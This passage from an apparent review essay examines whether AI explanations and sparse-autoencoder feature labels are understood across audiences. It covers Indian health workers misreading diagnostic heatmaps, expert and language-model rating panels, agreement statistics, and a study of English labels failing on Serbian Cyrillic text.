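They also tended to defer to machines. Several compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, which gives a reading without reasons, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". Health workers also treated *ASHABot* (2024), a chatbot that answers their medical questions, as an authority. Deference is a better explanation for accepting a wrong diagnosis than for misreading a legend, although someone who thinks the app is infallible has little reason to study its explanations closely. Some of the deference may have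 been towards the researchers, who were wealthier and better educated and conducted the interviews with a member of the partner organization present.

Okolo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the problem came from their pictures, the complexity of the medical information, or LIME and SHAP. The interviews cannot separate these causes because nearly all the workers were new to both AI and this kind of chart, and nobody from another group saw the same screens. Showing the screens to hospital nurses in Delhi and London would help. If both groups read them easily, the design would be less likely to be the cause. If both struggled, the problem would not be specific to village health workers.

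The interviews also show that these misreadings occur, but not how common they are. All the workers came from one region through one organization, and the researchers kept changing the screens during the study. Even if the 35 workers had been a random sample and had all seen the same screen, one success would be compatible with anywhere from about 0.1% to 15% of health workers being able to use the colour bar.

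Some of this behaviour also appears outside rural India. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they used an AI to plan nurses' shifts. Participants welcomed the explanations, but these did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's advice or how confident they felt. They looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which suggests that they read the explanation instead of checking the plan. Three participants missed the explanations completely.

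### Simpler designs and training

The gap between these workers and other users might be easy to close if badly designed charts and lack of practice caused most of the misreadings. Okolo and colleagues tried several simpler designs during the study. They first replaced yellow and grey with dark and light pink, but workers mistook the darker areas for more severe jaundice. They then removed colour entirely. On the new LIME screen, they outlined the important parts of the body and added a sentence to explain that these had contributed more to the prediction.

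Removing colour helped some of the workers. One explained that the circled parts played a larger role in identifying moderate jaundice, while the other parts gave the computer less information, which is essentially correct. But most workers continued to see the circles as symptoms. The paper reports in its findings that only a few workers benefited, yet claims in its discussion that removing colour "drastically improved" understanding. The findings are more convincing because they give details of individual workers' answers. Even the workers who improved may have done so partly because the interviewers gave some of them a fair amount of help.

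The case for training is stronger than these results suggest, because the workers had little time to learn. The researchers recorded 15 hours of audio, about 26 minutes per worker, covering two unfamiliar explanations and many questions. By contrast, the graduates who judged the wavy curves practised on 20 examples with feedback before their test. Many of the health workers asked for training, and people in similar jobs have learned harder things. Sehgal and colleagues cite a South African programme in which lay HIV counsellors practised a demanding interviewing technique for a year, with regular feedback, and those who completed it improved.

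Vota (2026) does not accept that training is the answer. *Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions* argues that health workers who distrust AI understand it perfectly well, and that the industry mistakes their reasonable judgement for a lack of skill. That may be true of some workers and some products, but the women in Uttar Pradesh trusted an app whose workings they could not describe.

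Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2024) tried interactive, "explorable" explanations with Indian health workers, and *ASHABot* credits this approach with reducing overreliance on AI. That is encouraging, but less reliance does not by itself show better understanding. A worker may rely less on an app because she has learned where it fails, or simply because she has become suspicious of it.

A more radical change would be to explain which symptoms had led to the diagnosis. The workers wanted to know this, and they had little use for a map of influential pixels. An older project suggests that health staff can challenge an AI when its reasons concern their own work. *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (2020) describes a system built for an Indian health charity to identify nurse-midwives who recorded data carelessly. The charity's field staff, who may have had more schooling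 than village health workers, rejected the first version's conclusions. They were right, because three of its rules judged the nurse-midwives by whether patients had gone for tests, which depended more on the patients.

The George Institute's *AI designs Community health workers* (2025) argues that developers should design AI tools with the workers, whose views they have seldom considered. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a position paper, recommends plain-language explanations in local languages for patients in sub-Saharan Africa but did not test any.

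Plainer explanations also carry a risk. Sehgal and colleagues describe an experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues in which ASHAs read a health chatbot's answers to invented cases. The ASHAs preferred answers told as stories to purely factual ones, but the stories led them to accept the chatbot's advice uncritically in ambiguous cases. A list of symptoms could have the same effect, especially if a language model wrote it and it did not match what the diagnostic model had used. Any test of a simpler design should therefore include cases in which the AI is wrong and count how many the workers catch.

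## Researchers and language models as judges of feature labels

The health workers in Uttar Pradesh were at least the app's intended users. Explanations of features, the directions inside a model that become active on certain inputs, have rarely been tested in a comparable way. Researchers in the field rated most of the early explanations themselves, and language models now do much of the rating.

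### How a person rates a feature

A rater first sees the texts on which a feature was most active, with the words that activated it highlighted. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that was active on "round" in a phrase about a bowl, "circular" in one about craters on the Moon, and "round" again in a description of a mosquito bite. After reading 15 such extracts, most English speakers would write a label like "words for round shapes". In a typical study, the rater then marks the feature as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable.

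Other features are much harder to read. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes one that helps a model predict the word "board". If "blackboard" appeared earlier in a text, the feature becomes active when "black" appears again. The highlighted words have nothing else in common, so the rater has to notice that "board" followed each of them earlier in the text. Interpretability researchers know to look for this pattern, which they call induction, but someone who had never heard of it would probably mark the feature as not interpretable. About 5% of the active features in one of the autoencoders were of this type.

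A rater's "no" can therefore mean that the feature has no pattern or that the rater missed it. Reading the display also takes some practice. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used darker shades of blue for stronger activity and listed the words whose probability changed most when they switched the feature off. The health workers had trouble with colour scales simpler than this one.

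### The panels of 2024

Two of the best-known rating studies come from a team at Google DeepMind. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested a new autoencoder design, and *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) tested its successor, JumpReLU. Kissane and colleagues studied attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Marks and colleagues looked for groups of features that together produce a behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

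| Study | Ratings | Who the raters were |
|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gated autoencoders | 5 people rated 150 features of one model, and 7 people rated 192 of another | "Expert human raters" |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU | 5 people gave 405 ratings | Not stated |
| Kissane and colleagues | 2 people rated 30 features from each of 14 autoencoders | Two of the authors |
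| Marks and colleagues | Scores from 0 to 100; number of people not stated | Machine learning researchers |

The raters of the gated autoencoders are called "expert", which could mean authors, colleagues or outsiders. The acknowledgements thank a colleague for "help with feature labelling", so at least one rater was probably close to the project. The JumpReLU study followed the same procedure and gives no information about its five raters. None of the four papers reports the raters' countries, first languages or education.

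Marks and colleagues give the most useful description of their raters, but in an appendix. In the main text they call the raters "human crowdworkers", which suggests anonymous workers on a platform like MTurk, so a reader who skipped the appendix would take this for a test on lay people. In the appendix they explain that the raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme. They acknowledge that this choice "certainly influenced" their results and expect that a random sample of people would have varied more in their ratings.

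Their raters gave randomly chosen neurons (a model's original units) an average of 32.6 out of 100 for interpretability, and randomly chosen sparse features 52.8. Features that mattered for a particular task scored higher, at 62.3 for grammatical agreement and 81.5 for guessing people's professions from their biographies. Other readers would probably also rank features above neurons, because nobody can find a pattern in a neuron that has none. The score of 52.8 is less likely to hold, because features for programming code or induction may be clear to these raters but meaningless to most other people.

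The gated study was better designed than its vague description of the raters suggests. Raters saw features in random order and, with one exception caused by a software fault, did not know which autoencoder or part of the model each feature came from. Each person rated features of both the old and the new design, so a strict rater lowered the scores of both. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the new design scored 0.13 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that the two were comparable.

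This study design removes the effect of a rater's general strictness, but it cannot rule out that experts and other readers would compare the autoencoders differently. If the new autoencoder found more features that only a programmer could recognise and fewer that anyone could, experts might rate the two autoencoders as equal while other readers clearly preferred the old one. There is no particular reason to expect this, but ratings from experts alone could not reveal it.

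Kissane and colleagues' statistics had a similar gap. They judged an average of 80% of the features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to be interpretable, and calculated an interval for each layer. For example, in a layer where they judged 80% of the 30 sampled features interpretable, the interval ran from 61.4% to 92.3%. This interval reflects the chance involved in sampling the features, but not the possibility that two other people might have judged them differently. The two authors also inspected the features together, so they had no independent ratings to compare. They acknowledged that their judgements were subjective and expected errors in both directions.

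### What agreement between judges measures

Researchers usually address worries about subjectivity by having two people rate the same features independently. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders judge 40 explanations of how a feature links a model's input to its output. For example, a feature might become active on words about cats and make the model more likely to write "cute" or "lovely". Neither researcher saw the other's ratings or the scores a language model had given.

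The two researchers each rated how plausible each feature's explanation was from 1 to 5, and Liu and colleagues counted 4 or more as a pass. The researchers agreed on whether a feature passed in 92.5% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.826. They also classified the relationship between the two ends of each feature as equivalent in meaning, shifted or unconnected, and agreed on 70.0% of the features, with a kappa of 0.576.

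A constructed example shows why kappa's correction for chance matters. Two researchers, Ana and Ben, each judge whether 100 features are interpretable:

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 70 | 5 |
| Ana: no | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 90 features, so the raw agreement is 0.90. Each answers yes for 75% of the features, so chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.73.

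Now suppose both had said yes to 90 features, and each had said yes alone to five of the other ten. Raw agreement would still be 0.90. But each would have said yes 95% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa would be (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = −0.05, which is no better than guessing. A panel that finds nearly everything interpretable can report high raw agreement without showing that its members can tell good features from bad.

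By the same formula, the real panel's raw agreement of 70.0% and kappa of 0.576 imply a chance agreement of about 29%. Chance agreement would have been at least a third if both researchers had used the three categories in the same proportions. They must therefore have used the categories at different rates, so some of their disagreement was systematic.

The three experts in *DECODE* also differed systematically when they diagnosed why automated labelling had failed on particular features, with pairwise kappas from 0.481 to 0.663. They differed mainly in how readily they accepted a label as a good explanation instead of considering the feature too noisy. A majority vote on features that several experts had judged changed 21 labels, for a net gain of nine correct ones. Voting works well against this sort of disagreement because the other experts can outvote an unusually strict one, but it can't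 correct a mistake that all three make.

Marks and colleagues noticed such a mistake among their raters, who often labelled a feature by the topic of the texts, for example "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as whether the highlighted words were plural nouns. If two raters both wrote "politics" for a plural-noun feature, they would agree but both be wrong.

Agreement between similar judges therefore measures reliability, which is how consistently people of that kind apply the rating. Other people may rate the same features very differently. Suppose two schoolteachers with no training in AI judge the same 100 features that Ana and Ben judged. They both say yes to 20 and no to 70, and they disagree on the other ten, with each teacher saying yes to five. Their kappa is also 0.73, so the teachers are as reliable as the researchers.

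But each teacher says yes to only 25 features. If one teacher's 25 are all among Ana's 75, the teacher and Ana both say yes to 25 features, both say no to 25 and disagree on 50. Chance agreement between them is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, and their kappa is (0.50 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.20. A panel of 50 researchers would give a more precise estimate of the 0.73, but finding the 0.20 requires asking both researchers and teachers about the same features.

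Tests of this kind exist for other tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared German-speaking crowd workers with an independent expert at marking hate speech in TikTok comments. The expert marked 120 of the same comments without seeing the workers' answers and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73). Agreement rose to 96.3% on comments where the crowd had been unanimous. The crowd was thus a good substitute for that expert on that task, especially on the easy comments. The choice of comments matters a great deal, since two crowd workers agreed with each other over 90% of the time on clear-cut topics but only 56–69% on contested ones.

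### How language models became the judges

People rate features slowly. The reference diagnoses for *DECODE* took about eight hours to produce, and a single autoencoder in that paper has 16,384 features. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) studied a model that assigns billing codes to clinical notes. They said they developed automated measures of how understandable their features were because expert annotation is expensive. Doctors' time is particularly expensive, so researchers have the strongest incentive to do without specialised readers for the features that most need them.

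In 2023, Bills and colleagues proposed the most widely used alternative, originally for single neurons. Like Anthropic's interpretability score, it measures how well a language model's predictions from a label correlate with the feature's actual activity. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash both to write the labels and to predict activity on a scale from 0 to 10. They scored 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders, about 380 times as many as their five human raters had judged.

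Two details make those scores harder to interpret. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts from which it had written the labels, so a label could score well by describing those few texts closely. And when Rajamanoharan and colleagues labelled the features of an autoencoder with random, untrained weights, the correlations were much lower but still clearly above zero, so a positive score is not enough to show that a feature means anything. The researchers also said it was unclear how either the human or the automated scores related to a feature's practical usefulness.

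Detection scoring gives the judge a simpler task. The judge reads a label and a batch of new texts, then lists the texts in which it expects the feature to be active anywhere. In the example from Jin and colleagues, the label concerned round and circular shapes. The 15 new texts included one about a "circular polished silver bezel", several that had nothing to do with shapes, and one about the eleventh round of a racing season, so the judge had to decide whether a round in a competition counts. The score is the share of texts judged correctly, and it should be compared with a baseline. If a feature was active on five of the 15 texts, a judge that listed no texts would score 67%.

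This test checks the language model's answers against the feature's recorded activity, so it doesn't rely on the model's opinion alone. Liu and colleagues use a stricter version, in which a language model writes some sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and some near misses that should not, and the researchers then measure how the feature responds. A label that passes is probably accurate, but a particular reader may still not understand it. For example, "Closing brackets in LaTeX equations" could get a perfect score from a language model and mean nothing to someone who has never used LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics.

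*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a formula that uses a feature's weights to decide whether the feature has a clear meaning. The researchers checked the formula against the verdicts of a language model, Llama 3 70B, and found substantial to near-perfect agreement. They suggest using the formula where even a language model would cost too much. The language model is already a substitute for human judges, so the formula's agreement with it is not evidence of how people would judge the features.

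### How researchers checked the substitution

Jin and colleagues compared their automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with three people recruited at a university and paid the university's standard rate. Unlike the specialist panels of 2024, these annotators had a high-school level of English. Each made 450 predictions, across 30 features, about whether a feature would be active on a text. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's.

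Jin and colleagues do not report kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Raw agreement can mislead when most of the right answers are "no", but here the correction would not change the conclusion that the people and the language model picked out nearly the same texts. If both judges expected activity on four of every 15 texts, chance agreement would be 61% and kappa about 0.93. If they expected it on only one in 15, kappa would be about 0.78.

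The three annotators' scores for individual features matched GPT-5-mini's less closely, with correlations of 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 (average 0.74). This is compatible with 97.3% agreement because the automated scores averaged about 0.9 out of 1, so most features were close to the maximum and a few differing predictions could change their order. Researchers who use the scores to compare whole autoencoders can tolerate this, but it is a bigger problem for someone who needs to know whether a particular label is reliable.

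A more serious limitation is that the annotators did not use the language model's labels. They read the same 15 highlighted texts as the model, wrote their own description of each feature and made their predictions from that. The experiment shows that people and a language model make similar predictions when given the same evidence, but not that the annotators could have understood the model's labels. Jin and colleagues also don't report how often the three annotators agreed with one another, so readers can't tell whether the model agreed with them as much as they agreed among themselves.

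Liu and colleagues did make that comparison. The pass or fail decisions of their automated judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched one researcher's on 38 of 40 features and the other's on 37. The two researchers matched each other on 37. By this measure, the language model could stand in for either researcher as well as the other researcher could. However, a sample of 40 features leaves considerable uncertainty, and the test involved only two people, both specialists.

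Language models can also disagree with one another. When Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the judging on a larger set of features, it reached the same pass or fail decision as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 87.1% of the descriptions of a feature's effects on output and on 80.4% of the explanations linking input to output. Jin and colleagues found correlations between 0.81 and 0.94 when they replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5, and the ranking of the five types of autoencoder they compared did not change. But both models come from OpenAI and may well share the same habits, which could explain some of their agreement.

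*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested automated labels on five medical experts. The labels described features from a system that retrieves medical texts. The experts used them to rate how likely each feature was to be active on a passage, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). Their averaged predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the features' actual activity and were right for 27 of 30 passages.

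This is the best evidence here that automated labels can make sense to readers outside AI research, but the test was easy. The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the experts never saw a label that the automated method had rated as poor. Averaging five predictions also evens out individual mistakes, so a single doctor would probably do somewhat worse. A harder test would include low-scoring labels, to see whether doctors also struggle with them.

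### Whose reading a language model imitates

If a language model replaces a human judge, its answers should resemble those of the people who will read the labels. Researchers had begun to describe language models as matching "human" performance when Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked, in *Which Humans?*, which people the models resembled. They gave OpenAI's GPT models psychological questions and compared the answers with those of people around the world. The models answered most like people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies, and the resemblance weakened as a country's cultural distance from the US grew (correlation −0.70).

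The models they tested are now several generations old. The 2026 comparison of AI advice with local values in ten countries suggests that the tendency partly persists, but it found an exception for Japan, so a language model may not always answer like an American.

These tests measure values and styles of thinking, and we lack good evidence that their results carry over to reading feature labels. One of the tasks does resemble labelling, though. Atari and colleagues asked the model which two of three things belong together, and it tended to group them by category, as Western participants do. Someone who writes a label must also decide what a set of texts has in common. Given passages about nurses, thermometers and hospital beds, one reader might write "medical terms" and another "caring for a sick person". Both labels would help predict the next text, but some readers might find one more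 natural than the other. Researchers could test this by having people in several countries write labels for the same features, and then having each group use the other groups' labels.

Language models probably differ from human readers more in knowledge than in culture. A leading model can read programming code, chemical formulae and Latin abbreviations, and no person can match its range. So if a model can't use a label, a person probably can't either, but a model's success is weak evidence that a nurse or a lawyer could use it.

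Researchers can try to narrow this gap by telling a language model to answer as a particular kind of person and treating its answers as those of participants in a user study. Such simulations are useful for finding confusing wording before people see it. But a simulation would have to reproduce misreadings as unexpected as those in Uttar Pradesh, where one health worker mistook a confidence level for a body temperature. A language model told to play a health worker with a middle-school education might make some mistakes, but researchers would have to interview real health workers to learn whether they make the same ones. A simulation checked against American crowd workers would have the same limits as the crowd workers.

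### When researchers are the right judges

Many interpretability researchers would reply that none of this matters for their work, because feature labels are tools for specialists. Hospitals, similarly, do not test whether patients can read an MRI scan. If only researchers use the labels, a panel of researchers represents the target population better than a sample of the general public would. On this view, the raters from ARENA were a good choice, and the only mistake was calling them crowd workers.

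Results from actual use support this reply. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. The classifier learned to rely on gender and was only 61.9% accurate on balanced data. A person then read the features it used and removed those that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after some retraining, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

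That improvement is stronger evidence than any rating, whether or not a schoolteacher could have achieved it. But it did depend on what the reader knew, and specialists don't all share that knowledge. One of the removed features responded to words about women and made the model more likely to write "husband" and "née". A reader who didn't know that "née" introduces a married woman's original surname would have had one less clue that the feature concerned gender.

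Most panels also represent only some kinds of researcher. Two authors who have spent months with their own autoencoder know what kinds of feature to expect and have an interest in finding them readable. Their verdict is therefore weaker evidence of how other researchers would judge the labels than a blinded panel's would be. A fair test of a specialist tool would use specialists who did not build it and who differ in subject and first language as much as its users do. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to checking automated tools that search records of AI behaviour, similarly recommends several raters for subjective questions and notes that specialised topics often need subject experts.

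The reply fails when labels reach other readers, as some are meant to. Wu and colleagues justify their work on billing codes by citing the need to maintain patients' trust. In one of their examples, an older method had highlighted the word "and" as evidence for a wound infection. Using their features, they found that the model's representation of this "and" also carried the idea of a wound failing to heal. A medical coder or a doctor would have to judge whether that explains anything. Auditors may also rely on labels, and some users work in languages other than English, although labels are usually written in English.

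Researchers also use terms that do not limit interpretability to a specialist audience. Marks and colleagues call their features "human-interpretable" in their abstract, and Wu and colleagues call theirs "human interpretable". Peters and Carman would probably class both as unrestricted claims. "Interpretable to machine learning researchers" would match the ratings that Marks and colleagues collected, and the narrower claim would not diminish a tool that they built for such researchers.

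## English feature labels tested on Serbian text

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested feature labels on English, Russian and Serbian text. Features often stayed inactive on Serbian translations of sentences that had activated them in English and Russian. A label such as "diseases and conditions" doesn't mention a language, so someone who reads it will probably assume that the feature becomes active whenever a text is about disease, in any language.

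A label can also fail because a reader misunderstands it. Karne did not study this. Most of the evidence comes from research on how speakers of different languages describe pictures and use words.

### One language in two alphabets

Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and both are in everyday use. The word for water, for example, can be written *voda* or *вода*, and a simple program can convert Cyrillic text to Latin letter by letter without losing anything. If a model processes the two versions differently, the cause cannot be their meaning, wording or grammar. Researchers could also convert other languages to Latin letters, but Karne points out that models rarely encounter such text, so its unfamiliarity might explain any difference.

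Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, educational books and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Each of these versions also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison, which made 3,600 texts.

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases. Two native speakers of each language then checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases and 90.7% of the Russian ones unchanged, but only 70.7% of the Serbian ones. They corrected the rest, typically by changing one to three words. The rougher Serbian paraphrases have little effect on the main results, because Karne tested the features on the professional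 Serbian translations.

### How many features the versions share

The model was Google's Gemma-3-27B, which processes text in 62 successive steps, or layers. Karne recorded which features were active at the end of each sentence, when the model had processed all of it. The Jaccard index measures how far the active features of two texts overlap. If A and B are the two sets of active features, it is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

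J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an English sentence activates 22 features, its Russian paraphrase activates 20, and 12 of these features are activated by both. Together the sentences activate 22 + 20 − 12 = 30 different features, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 12/30 = 0.40.

Across all layers, an English sentence had an average overlap of 0.39 with its Russian paraphrase and 0.13 with an unrelated Russian sentence. If each text activated 22 features, about the average in one of the middle layers, an overlap of 0.39 would mean about 12 shared features and 0.13 about five. The paraphrase differed from the English sentence in language, alphabet and wording, so the extra seven features most plausibly respond to meaning. In the lower-middle layers, the overlap with the paraphrase reached 0.57.

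Switching Serbian text between Cyrillic and Latin script had the smallest effect, with an average overlap of 0.73. Rewording an English sentence gave an overlap of 0.63, and translating between Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic, gave 0.50. Karne found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another company, although the overlaps were lower.

### Where labelled features stayed inactive

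Two versions of a sentence can share many features even if a particular label describes its feature poorly. To test individual labels, Karne selected features active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and looked up their labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Claude Sonnet had generated these labels automatically. A separate language model then sorted them, and Karne discarded the third of them that did not simply describe content. Most of the discarded labels concerned spelling, formatting or particular words. The remaining labels included "musical instruments" and "Olympic athletes".

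The miss rate is the share of cases in which a selected feature is inactive on another version of the same sentence. Each case is one feature paired with one sentence. For example, if one feature is active on eight sentences in both English and Russian, and another on 12, there are 20 cases. If the features are active on the Serbian version in only 14 of them, the miss rate for Serbian is 6/20 = 30%.

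| Layer | Reworded English | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of the reworded English sentences, 15.4% of the Russian ones and, averaged over the two alphabets, 30.1% of the Serbian ones. They missed Serbian sentences in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin script (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), although the two versions differ only in their letters. For example, a feature labelled "male names" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about two injured men, Edgar Veguilla and Kristoffer Schneider, but active on the other three versions. At layer 16, the alphabet made no detectable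 difference.

The labels worked less well in Serbian than in English, but they still carried a lot of information. At layer 53, the features were active on about 65% of the Cyrillic versions and only about 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences.

Karne's main finding is that features missed Serbian up to four times as often as reworded English. That comparison favours English, because every selected feature had already been active on the original English sentence, and a paraphrase repeats most of what could have activated it. No feature had to be active on Serbian text to be selected. Selecting features on Serbian and Russian instead would have removed English's advantage and probably narrowed the gap, so Karne describes the gaps between languages as upper bounds. Russian had the same advantage as English, and features missed Serbian about twice as often as Russian. The comparison between Serbian's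 two alphabets is the most reliable, because Karne used neither Serbian version to select features.

Karne's way of recording activity probably also raised the miss rates. A feature that was active on the Serbian word for "mice" but inactive by the full stop would count as a miss, even though someone searching a whole document for texts about mice would still find that sentence. The same method was used for all four versions, so it affects the size of the miss rates more than their order.

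### Why Serbian does worse

Karne suggests that features are less reliable on kinds of text the model saw less often in training. English is the main language of 40–45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, compared with about 6–7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. One estimate is that Serbs use Latin letters about 70% of the time. Miss rates rise as the kind of text becomes rarer. The explanation is plausible, but Common Crawl is only a rough guide to what Google trained Gemma on, and four versions are too few to establish a relationship.

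The sparse autoencoder may also be partly responsible. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), researchers train most sparse autoencoders on English text only. The paper compared otherwise identical autoencoders trained on English and on multilingual Wikipedia text, and the multilingual ones generally gave better control over the language in which a model answered. It did not test feature labels. But if an autoencoder was trained mainly on English, a feature might fail to activate on a Serbian sentence even though the language model itself represents the concept well.

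Some features depend much more heavily on language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 languages and found 540 features in a small Llama model that were active mainly in one of them. Most were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. This fits Karne's finding that the gap between English and Serbian widened in later layers. Andrylie and colleagues also had a language model label the language-specific features. It described one English-specific feature as responding to fragments of conversation and narrative, and another as responding to the structural elements of formal writing, without mentioning English in either label.

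### What a miss says about the label

Karne personally checked 60 of the misses. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the texts on which the feature was most active. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences (95% interval 46% to 70%). For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It was active on the English and Russian versions, so it was presumably responding to something the label left out.

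In such cases, a reader would not have expected the feature to be active in any language. The label is incomplete, but the Serbian miss doesn't contradict it. The true rate at which features miss their labelled concept could therefore differ considerably from 30%, but it cannot be calculated from this check because Karne did not examine a similar sample of sentences on which the features were active in Serbian.

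Two further results suggest the problem lies more in the features than in the wording of their labels. When Karne used labels from another language model, Gemini Flash Lite, the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses at layer 53 was 1.36, almost the same as before. The ratios were also similar when Karne included features with any kind of label. Improving a label could alert readers that a feature is unreliable in Serbian, but would not make the feature respond more often.

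When a feature missed a Serbian version, the model may still have recognised the concept through a more general feature, perhaps one for sport instead of Olympic athletes. Karne did not check for this. The label test gave similar results on two smaller Gemma models, and in the smallest, the features missed 53.8% of the Serbian versions at the last layer tested. The test covered only Google's Gemma models, so it is unknown whether labels for other companies' models fail in the same way. The features might miss even more in languages less closely related to Russian than Serbian is.

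Karne proposes that labelling systems either use example texts from several languages or flag features that respond inconsistently to translations of the same sentence. The second idea seems especially practical, since professional translations already exist for many languages and the check needs no human judges. Neither idea was tried in this experiment.

### How speakers of different languages describe the same thing

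The native speakers in Karne's study judged paraphrases and never saw a feature label. No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers of different languages understand feature labels equally well. Research on picture descriptions gives some idea of what such an experiment might find, because labelling a feature and describing a picture both mean deciding what is worth mentioning.

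*A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions* (2023) gives the example of a photograph captioned in English as a man gesturing to two women and in Chinese only as three people talking. Both captions are correct, but a label based on the English one might mention men and women, while a label based on the Chinese one might mention conversation.

A difference between two captions could reflect only the two people who wrote them. In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2024) compared descriptions of the same 3,600 images in 31 languages. Speakers of all the languages usually mentioned people, animals and food when these were visible, and rarely mentioned bags or jewellery. The languages differed most in how often speakers mentioned the sky, plants and mountains. Speakers of neighbouring and related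 languages tended to mention more similar things, although the correlations were weak (0.34 for geographical distance and 0.26 for relatedness).

In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) analysed seven of the languages in the same collection. On average, captions in any two languages shared only 63.1% of the objects they mentioned and 39.5% of the relations between objects. Three captions in different languages mentioned 4.35 different objects on average, compared with 2.98 for three captions in one language.

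Some of these differences may be between individuals rather than languages. Berger and Ponti report that the collection employed only two people per language, so three captions in different languages came from three people, while three in the same language came from at most two. They therefore compared English and Japanese in a much larger collection and found that Japanese speakers mentioned clothing far more often.

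Captions are better evidence of how people would write labels than of how they would read them. A Chinese speaker who wrote "three people are talking" would easily understand "a man gestures to two women". Similarly, a Serbian reader might understand an English label that they would never have chosen.

### Whether translated words mean the same

Readers could misunderstand a label if the closest words in their own language cover different things. Languages group even household objects differently. According to *Native-likeness in second language lexical categorization reflects individual language history*, English speakers distinguish bottles from other containers by shape, material and contents together, and a learner has to work out how these combine.

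Learners often don't fully master such distinctions. *Bilingual Object Naming* cites research in which people who had learned English as a second language still named containers and dishes differently from native speakers after many years in an English-speaking environment. English would also be a second language for most Serbian readers. They would probably agree with native speakers about a typical bottle and disagree about some jars and flasks, so they might make slightly different predictions about when a "bottles" feature is active.

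Native speakers of the same language don't always agree either. In *The Multilingual Picture Database* (Duñabeitia, Baciero and colleagues, 2022), people named 500 pictures of everyday objects in 32 languages or national varieties. On average, the most common name for a picture made up 86.8% of the valid answers in that language. Any comparison between Serbian and English readers would need to allow for this disagreement within each language.

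Different names also don't necessarily mean different concepts. *Similarity judgments reflect both language and cross-language tendencies*, a reanalysis of earlier experiments, found that speakers of different languages sorted containers into similar piles, though their native language had some influence. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026), 253 speakers of eight languages rated how strongly 207 basic concepts were associated with things like colour, emotion and movement. A pattern shared by all participants explained 65.78% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between languages explained 4.20%.

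That is good evidence against the idea that speakers of different languages have wholly different concepts. But the 207 concepts come from a standard list of very basic vocabulary, and many feature labels are more specialised. Readers may differ more over "corporate business" or "emergency preparedness" than over "water".

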